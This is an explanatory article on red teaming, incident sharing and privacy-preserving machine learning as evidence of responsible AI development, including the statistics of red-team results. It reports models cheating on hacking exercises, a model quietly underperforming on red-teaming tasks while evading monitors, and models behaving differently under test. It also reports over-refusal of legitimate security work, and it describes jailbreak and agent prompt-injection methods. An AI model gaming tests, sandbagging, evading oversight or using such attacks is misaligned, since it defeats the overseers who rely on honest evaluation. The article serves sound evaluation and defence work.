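# Red teaming, incident sharing and privacy-preserving machine learning as evidence of responsible AI development

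## Claims about AI development and the problem of checking them

Red teaming, incident sharing and privacy-preserving machine learning can produce evidence about how responsibly a company develops artificial intelligence. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws before someone hostile does. In incident sharing, a developer tells others what went wrong with its systems. Privacy-preserving machine learning techniques limit what anyone can learn about a model or the data behind it, while still letting people use the model. The three have little in common technically, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed them, along with seven other mechanisms, as ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about themselves.

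By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. Such statements are hard to check because the company making them also holds most of the facts that would confirm or refute them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or making a model harder to attack.

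Those reasons probably don't explain all of it, because companies in the same business differ so much. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), researchers from four American universities scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed their criteria and added four companies that all ranked in the bottom half.

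AI developers benefit from reporting good news about their systems. They also decide whether those systems are safe enough to release while competing for customers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a structural conflict of interest. The paper describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and notes that readers can rarely tell from public documents whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Miles Brundage, the paper's first author, spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that argues for outside audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." He compared them with makers of vacuum cleaners, whose batteries are tested against a safety standard by independent laboratories, so buyers need not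 rely on the manufacturer's word.

A developer's word is weak evidence even when it is honest. Suppose two companies both publish the sentence "we take safety seriously", but one spent a year testing its model and the other spent a week. Either company can publish the sentence however little testing it did, so readers learn almost nothing from it about which company wrote it. The careful company has paid for a year of testing and has no way to show it.

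### What makes a claim verifiable

Brundage and colleagues (2020) use "verifiable claim" to mean a statement that could turn out to be false and that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. The evidence only has to make the claim more or less likely to be true. This is a looser standard than "formal verification" in computer science, which means a mathematical proof that a system has some property.

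*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives sample claims that vary widely in how easily they can be checked. One is a promise to act, broadly, in line with society's interests, and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle whether a company had broken it. Another is a promise to follow the data usage protocols the company has specified, which an auditor can test by comparing the protocols with the logs of who opened which files.

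"We take safety seriously" can go through the same treatment. A testable replacement might be: "Before release, ten outside testers spent 200 hours trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of this model, and we have published every attempt that worked." Someone could interview the testers, look at their contracts and count the attempts. The new claim is also far smaller than the old one, since it covers one danger, one group of testers and one version of the model. Brundage and colleagues list this tension among the main limits of their approach: narrow properties are easier to verify, and the general ones are what society mostly cares about. (Engineers in aviation and nuclear power try to bridge the distance with assurance cases, structured arguments that link a broad claim to narrower ones and those to evidence.)

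Vague commitments cause trouble even when they are checked seriously. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 on into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording, such as whether the company "advances privacy". It then scores 16 companies on what they had published up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

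The study measured how much evidence was public, not how well the companies behaved, so that 17% is not a measure of their security. A zero meant that the researchers found no sufficient public documentation, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. For the most part, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment. That advice has not been widely adopted. As late as September 2026, Cotra (2026) complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

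### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. It has 59 authors, whose 30 affiliations include universities, non-profits, and companies such as Google and Intel. The lead author and several others worked at OpenAI, so people employed by developers helped write the list of ways to check developers, though that is no reason to dismiss it. OpenAI wrote in *Improving verifiability*, its summary of the report, that it would be looking to adopt several of the mechanisms. It didn't specify which ones or by when, so the claim is barely verifiable by the report's standard.

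"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" sorts its mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims into three groups. Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives or make their conduct visible. Software mechanisms concern the properties of particular AI systems, and hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines and who has access to them.

| Group | Mechanism | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | Independent experts see confidential material and assess the developer's claims |
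| Institutional | Red team exercises | People attack the system to find its flaws |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pay outsiders who report flaws |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers tell others about failures |
| Software | Audit trails | Developers keep a traceable log of how they built and ran a system |
| Software | Interpretability | Researchers work out how a model arrives at its outputs |
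| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical limits on what anyone can learn about data or models |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning | Chip features that protect data and models from theft |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Detailed accounts of the computing power that a project used |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Public money for computing, so that academics can test industry's claims |

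Progress on some of these recommendations has been slow. The first was a task force to study third-party auditing, and leading AI labs did not agree to hire external safety auditors until December 2026, with a deadline of 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

A shorter follow-up, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2021. It kept the seven institutional and software mechanisms, grouped by how they help, and left out the hardware mechanisms. Red teaming and privacy-preserving machine learning improve what developers do internally, while incident sharing helps people outside the company judge it. Avin, Belfield and colleagues added that the mechanisms should let developers earn trust "if they are trustworthy", a condition that a check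 does not meet if every company passes it, careful or careless.

### Three problems and three answers

Developers tend to picture their system working and often fail to anticipate how it will break or how someone will misuse it. A red team looks for these flaws by taking the attacker's role. Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers run red teaming exercises and share their tools and best practices. They also raised the idea of a professional community of red teamers working across companies, but warned that if everyone in it used the same methods, everyone would miss the same flaws and feel safer than they should.

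Incident sharing discloses failures that would otherwise stay inside the company where they happened. The 2020 paper defines an incident as any undesired or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that causes harm or could cause it. A company that reports an incident damages its own reputation, while everyone else learns from the failure. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem, made worse when a company cannot trust its competitors to share their own failures. The proposed solution was for a trusted third party to collect reports, anonymise them and publish them. Lawmakers have since made some reporting compulsory.

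A developer can promise to protect people's data, but those people cannot see whether it does. An employee or a thief might read the raw data, or someone might extract private details from the finished model or steal the model itself. Privacy-preserving machine learning replaces part of the promise with technical limits. Federated learning trains a model while the raw data stays on people's own devices, differential privacy adds controlled random noise so that no individual's data stands out, and encrypted computation processes data without decrypting it.

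The 2020 paper illustrates the use of noise with a survey. Suppose 1,000 people answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each first flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails, regardless of the truth. If 400 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin, because about 500 people got tails on the first flip and half of them then got heads. That leaves 150 yeses among the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. The researcher can estimate this share, but a yes doesn't reveal any individual's true answer, because about one in four people whose honest answer is no will also say yes.

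### Four questions to ask of the evidence

When a developer announces that it has done red teaming, shared incidents or used privacy-preserving machine learning, four questions help to establish how strongly the announcement supports a claim of responsible development. Each question needs a separate answer, because a good answer to one is only weak evidence of a good answer to the others.

1. Does the practice exist? This is the easiest to establish, and much public checking stops here. The White House indicators on red teaming asked whether a company did it internally, whether it did it externally and which risks it covered. They did not ask how good the testers were.

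2. Did the developer do it well? Brundage and colleagues were careful on this point: knowing that a lab has a red team should raise confidence only to the extent that its methods are effective and it demonstrably uses them. In their 2026 paper Brundage and colleagues found that the results of red teaming depend on the skill of the testers, that most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user, and that companies and evaluators seldom publish a substantive threat model, meaning a statement of who might attack, by what means and to what end. Without those details a reader cannot tell a hard test from an easy one.

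3. Is the record complete? The 2020 authors conceded that incident sharing cannot answer this by itself. A company that regularly reports incidents shows that it finds some and admits to them, but it would take additional mechanisms to show that it reports them all. Ten published incidents are what one would see from a company that had ten, and also from a company that had a thousand and picked ten.

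4. Does it show that the system is safe, or that the data is private? Even an excellent test with a full record may fall short of the claim that people want to rest on it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that watching a model's behaviour can show that it has a capability but cannot show that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Privacy has its own version of the gap. A company may say, truthfully, that raw data never left its users' phones, while the trained model has memorised pieces of that data which someone can later extract.

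The two sides may also mean different things by "privacy". Differential privacy limits how confidently someone can tell whether a given person's record was in the dataset, but Brundage and colleagues note that non-experts may expect it to stop anyone from learning anything new about them. Even with that protection, a study that finds smokers get more lung cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who never took part.

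Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that good answers to all four questions do not make a developer behave responsibly. A claim that someone could check may go unchecked, because customers care about convenience and brand as well as privacy. The researchers also did not think customers should bear the burden of checking. Even when someone shows that a claim is false, the people it harms may lack the power to make the company change anything. Brundage and colleagues wrote that regulation will be necessary for that.

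## How a red team exercise is run

The name and basic idea of red teaming come from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to this game, while *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) connects it with the Cold War, when American forces had some of their own members play the Soviet Union. The aim was to find weak spots in a plan or in the thinking behind it. Israeli intelligence, for example, set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after its analysts had dismissed the Arab troop movements that preceded the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

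In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought red teaming into computer security, with independent teams playing attackers against classified systems. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew about it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, even though the 2020 report on verifiable claims had recommended it. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the riskiest models to share their red team results with the government, but the order is no longer in force.

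The term "red teaming" took on a broader meaning when it was applied to AI. AI red teams still look for ways to break into systems, but they also try to get a model to say or do things that its developer has forbidden. Deciding whether a paragraph of text is dangerous takes more judgement than deciding whether a break-in succeeded, and much of the work in a modern exercise goes into making that judgement consistent.

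### Choosing the attacker and the access

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes and runs code, and wants to know how much it would help criminals break into computer networks. The exercise starts with a threat model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that all the forum's member companies name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their safety frameworks. These frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs extra safeguards, so the choice of what to test affects the release.

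The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques, the stages and the likely damage. It also advises them to work out at which stages an attacker would need AI or benefit greatly from it. For the coding model, one scenario might be a gang without programmers that pays for an ordinary account and wants to extort money from a hospital. Another might be a government hacking unit that has stolen the model. Testers would learn little about the hacking unit from a test designed for the gang, because the two would have very different access.

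The gang would face the public product with all its defences, so testers who play the gang should get the same product and no special help. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists the usual defences: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these defences.

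If all the testers' attacks fail, the developer learns something about its defences but not much about what the model could do for someone who got round them. To find that out, testers need a version without safeguards. The deepest level of access is to the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, including a thief or, once a company has published them, any member of the public. Publishing the weights also rules out many of the measures that companies use to detect and disrupt misuse, as AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out. If a developer plans to publish its weights but tests only whether the unmodified model refuses, it is testing a defence that attackers can remove.

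### Fixing the scoring rule first

The coding model might explain how to use a port scanner, a program that finds open connection points on a network. Security staff use port scanners to find the points they should close, and criminals use them to find ways in, so one reviewer might record the answer as a failure and another as helpful. If the developer decides how to classify such cases after the results are in, it can lower its failure rate without changing the model by counting the borderline answers as acceptable.

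*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules for grading red team conversations at Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI labs, businesses and public bodies. Graders score each conversation twice. They first judge what the user was asking for from the prompt alone, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, working code brings a user closer than an explanation of an attack does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs to find a target.

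The two scores together determine the severity, from P2 (medium) to P0 (critical). A working scanner is rated P2 if the user asked to check their own code and P0 if the user named a target. Graders disregard cover stories and score the conversation as a whole, because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models, covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

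These percentages are cruder than the scoring method around them. Each prompt was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. Another AI model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on. The broad ranking is probably right because the gaps are so large, but a model that fails on under 1% of single messages could still fail far more often against a patient attacker. Scale also has a commercial interest in results that make testing look necessary.

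A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on these prompts but be useless to the defenders who, by Scale's account, ask most of the security questions. Scale therefore writes four prompts on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Its research group, Scale Labs, has measured how often models refuse legitimate defenders, using 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber defence competition. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how well models refuse harmful requests and how well they answer harmless ones.

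A jailbreak's severity also depends on when it is rated. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that considers how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but a developer's severity scores can fall without any improvement in its safeguards. Until recently each company could rate such findings in its own way. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November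 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a common rating system.

Judges can also overstate how dangerous a model is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and audited how they solved them. The models had cheated in 37.1% of their passes, for instance by finding the published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. A judge that checked only for the right answer would have made the models look much better at hacking than they were.

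### Four ways to find attackers

A developer's own staff are the obvious first choice for a red team because they know how the system works, can start long before release, and can speak directly to the people who will fix what they find. But they tend to look only for the harms that occur to them. Gillespie and colleagues compare them with the first content moderators at social media companies, who were also employees and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Employees may also have little training in law, languages or ethics, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. The main cost is salaries, which smaller companies may be unable to afford.

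Outside experts bring knowledge that the company lacks. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI got help from more than 50, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, which deals with abuse on online platforms. Some experts work for credits or prestige rather than money, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Others work for specialised vendors. In an earlier test, Scale AI's red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting any specific model. That makes comparisons between models fairer, but it probably understates what an attacker could do by studying one model and adapting to it. Companies can also use cheaper labour, as Anthropic did when it hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly and judge whether its answers were harmful.

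Public contests attract people whom recruiters would not have thought of. At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers removed technical barriers so that novices, and even children, could take part. The best-known contest today is the Arena, which the security company Gray Swan opened in September 2024. The Arena's top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models of that time within about a day.

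Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants in the new competition try to hijack AI agents, which browse the web and act for their users, by hiding instructions in material the agent will come across during a task, such as a web page. This takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing people has shrunk. The public Arena offers only models with safeguards. Gray Swan tests models without safeguards in private contests with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

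A red teaming contest collects many attempts from a crowd in the hope that a few of the participants are talented. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests, 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes so far. That is only about 12 cents of prize money per conversation, excluding the cost of building the test environments and keeping the community together. Most attempts fail. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. About 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages sent succeeded, with rates from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

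Automated attacks are the cheapest to repeat. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, split known jailbreaks into parts, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with the same software, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. The estimate was $58 for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

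A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because a reader can compare it with what a criminal might plausibly spend. But the figures assume an attacker who uses little effort and no insight. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Software that recombines known tricks is also unlikely to discover a new kind of trick. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites Microsoft's experience with 100 AI products, where automation widened coverage but people remained indispensable. An automated attacker that is an advanced model may also hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model underperforming on tasks such as red teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

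A sensible plan for the coding model would probably use software to test known attacks, so that human testers, who cost more, can look for unknown ones. A contest makes most sense later, once the developers have fixed the easy flaws and the product is close to the version the public will use.

### From the first attack to the system card

OpenAI has described an iterative attack phase in which it guesses which areas are riskiest, tests those and adjusts. Testers record every attempt, including failures, because the attack success rate is the share of all attempts that the judge counts as successful. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this rate is specific to a session and may differ in the next one, so testers should repeat their runs.

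The developer then has to decide what to fix. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, or adjust the classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block such requests. Either fix can make the product worse for honest users. Anthropic gave the classifiers of Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block some harmless requests in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. Developers may not fix problems that outsiders find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timelines and do not guarantee that they will act.

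After the fix, testers repeat the attacks that worked. They also repeat the harmless requests to check whether the model now refuses them. They should do the same with every new version. When FAR.AI examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a jailbreak already published for the previous model worked unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every field tested. Retrying a published attack takes almost no effort, so either nobody at DeepSeek did it or the company released the model anyway.

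Developers usually report the outcome in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Besides the threat model, a reader needs to know what access the testers had, how long they worked, how the judge decided and whether the success rate was measured before or after the fixes. Omitting such details can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on a set of hacking exercises but, according to Kouremetis, no audit for cheating, so readers could not tell how much of the model's success was due to skill.

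### The product and the organisation around the model

Contestants in the new Arena look for flaws in the whole product, which includes the model, its tools, its filters and whatever data it can reach. Some attacks work only on the product. For example, instructions on a web page can't affect a model until someone connects it to a browser. Other attacks work on the model alone but are stopped by a filter in the product. A developer that has tested only the model or only the product should not make claims about the other.

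Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming was meant to question a plan before anyone carried it out, and that AI companies have reduced it to hunting for flaws in existing models. They want red teams to examine all seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During maintenance, it would check whether staff receive so many false alarms that they would miss a real one. At retirement, it would check what happens to personal data left in old backups.

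This criticism of product testing was fairer in 2025 than it is now, because the Arena has moved to testing agents and Scale recommends doing so. It still applies to organisations, since none of the tests by Scale, Gray Swan or FAR.AI examined whether a warning from the red team would reach anyone with the power to delay a release. The wider programme is less developed than the narrow one, and Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems whose behaviour is partly random.

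A broader exercise that asks whether a company should have built something would also produce a different kind of evidence. The answer can't be expressed as an attack success rate, so a developer that wants to publish a number has a reason to keep testing models instead. An outsider could still check whether the broader exercise took place, who took part and what the company changed as a result.

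## What a red team result can prove

Suppose a developer claims that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent. One working set of instructions from the model refutes the claim, no matter how many other requests it refused. Refusals can't prove the claim, because the next request might succeed. A failure proves that the model can fail once someone has reproduced it to rule out a mistake by the judge. A null result, meaning a test in which nobody observed harmful behaviour, only makes high failure rates less probable.

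Developers are more likely to claim that a model fails rarely, or less often than its predecessor, than that it never fails. It takes some arithmetic to work out how much a red team's finding a failure, or finding none, should change our confidence in a claim about rates.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out the arithmetic by comparing two hypotheses about a model. If the model is dangerous, it gives a harmful answer to a share p₁ of the test prompts. If its risk is acceptable, it does so for a smaller share, p₀. A dangerous model answers any one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − p₁, and n prompts in a row with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ, as long as the prompts are independent of one another, like separate throws of a die. For the acceptable model the probability is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the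 second gives the likelihood ratio of a null result:

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

After a clean test, a reader multiplies their prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose the dangerous rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, 0.05%. (Kaur uses a halving because that is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.) A dangerous model would then give 520 harmless answers 59% of the time and an acceptable model 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. The test is therefore weak: someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that only to 43.5% after the model passes.

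If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the same 520 harmless answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.073, and a reader who put the probability of the dangerous rate at 50% should lower it to about 7%. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 in only about one test in 190. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how rare a failure the reader is worried about.

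A single failure among the 520 prompts needs the same care. At the lower pair of rates, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 61%. At the higher pair, it is evidence that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous model would have failed about five times. Kaur emphasizes that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the dangerous rate is above about 0.13%. That is correct but a little misleading, since above about 0.27% both results are evidence of safety. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the dangerous rate is between those two values.

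A developer who doesn't want to choose two hypotheses can instead report an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the rate at which n prompts would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, and it is roughly 3/n. Zero failures in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. Kaur points out that a laboratory already has the data it needs to publish this figure.

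The same rule applies to real null results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent, failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. That is a good result, but it is compatible with one attack in 50 succeeding.

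A bound also applies only to the setting the testers used. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which would put the success rate below 1.5%. When testers moved the attack to a system that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, more than ten times the bound from the coding environment. Neither test included extra safeguards.

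### How many prompts a claim needs

A developer can turn the formula round before testing and ask how many clean prompts it would take to reach a chosen likelihood ratio, τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

When failures are rare and the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one, this is close to −2 ln τ / p₁. Harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many prompts to rule out with the same confidence. These are Kaur's results for four dangerous rates:

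| What a clean result would achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is dangerous | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is dangerous should fall before release depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it should allow the release only after the odds have fallen a hundredfold. AdvBench is too small to support a hundredfold reduction even at a rate of 1%, though it is large enough for a tenfold one.

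If dangerous responses are rare enough, the required test becomes too large to run. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the largest feasible test, and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. Under those assumptions, no feasible test is good enough once the dangerous rate falls below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. This matters most for the worst harms. If a model gives usable help with a biological weapon once in every 100,000 requests for it, a test with 100,000 prompts still has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and a clean result would lower a reader's estimate from 50% only to about 38%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates. For harms that may fall below the threshold, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence.

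The ceiling of 100,000 looks low in one sense, since FAR.AI's software and Gray Swan's contestants have each sent more messages than that. But the formula assumes independent trials, and recombined versions of known jailbreaks are far from independent. Even a million independent prompts would only move the boundary to about one in 720,000.

The boundary also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. A stricter judge that also flags partial or borderline help finds more failures, and these may be frequent enough for their rate to be tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the far larger number that a deployed model will receive. This method can use information from queries that never produced a visible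 failure. However, it assumes that real users' queries will resemble the test queries, which is hardest to defend for deliberate attackers.

No amount of prompting provides much evidence for the broadest claim, that no attack could make a model produce a given output. A model that can produce the output but almost never does will pass nearly as often as one that can't, so the likelihood ratio of a null result stays close to 1.

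### Whether the test can tell safe models from unsafe ones

The harm rate depends on the prompts, the judge and the skill of the attackers as well as on the model. Kaur's formula covers all of these if p₁ is how often the whole procedure flags a dangerous model and p₀ is how often it flags an acceptable one. The evidence then comes from the difference between the two rates.

A hypothetical expert team breaks 90% of dangerous models in a week-long campaign, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and a reader who started with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous should drop to 10%. About 4,400 standard prompts would provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. If another team breaks 90% of all models, its failure to break the new one is no evidence, because failure is equally likely whether the model is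 dangerous or not. Both teams could advertise the same 90% success rate against dangerous models. The rates are invented, and Kaur offers no measurements for any real team.

A whole campaign counts as one trial here, even if an expert sends 100 messages, because each message is based on the answer to the last and so the messages are not independent tests. To repeat the trial, someone else has to start from the beginning without knowing what the first expert learned. Counting each message as a trial would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

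To estimate how often a procedure exposes dangerous models, testers need a positive control, meaning a model they already know has the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their procedure catches them. FAR.AI's comparison of four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides something similar. The attacks that found nothing against the two strongest models produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest. These successes show that the attacks can work, so the null results are stronger evidence of security than they would be alone. But they don't show that the attacks would have found an unusual weakness in a strong model.

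The acceptable rate is harder to measure, since testers would need a model they already know to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on the rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how well the test separates the two kinds of model.

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, for example by refusing requests it would otherwise answer or by performing worse than it can. The positive control then gives a misleading figure, because it measures how often the procedure catches a model that isn't hiding anything. A larger test may not help, because the model may infer at the start that it is being tested and behave well from then on. Thousands of clean answers would then all result from that one inference and provide little more evidence than a few would.

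### Why attempts are not independent

Benchmark prompts often come in families, with the same request reworded or the same template filled in differently. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest, so the later refusals add little evidence. The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts.

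Kaur found a real case of the problem in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that the model did worse than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. For one of those four, about half of the answers were bad. The card doesn't give the total number of bad answers, so nobody can work out how often a user would get one.

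Independence matters just as much for predicting what a persistent attacker could do. In a report dated 17 November 2026, Gray Swan gives a 1.4% chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons breaks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra within one attempt. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, each with that chance, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%.

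Repeated attempts usually succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. In an earlier Gray Swan test of prompt injection, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with 100.

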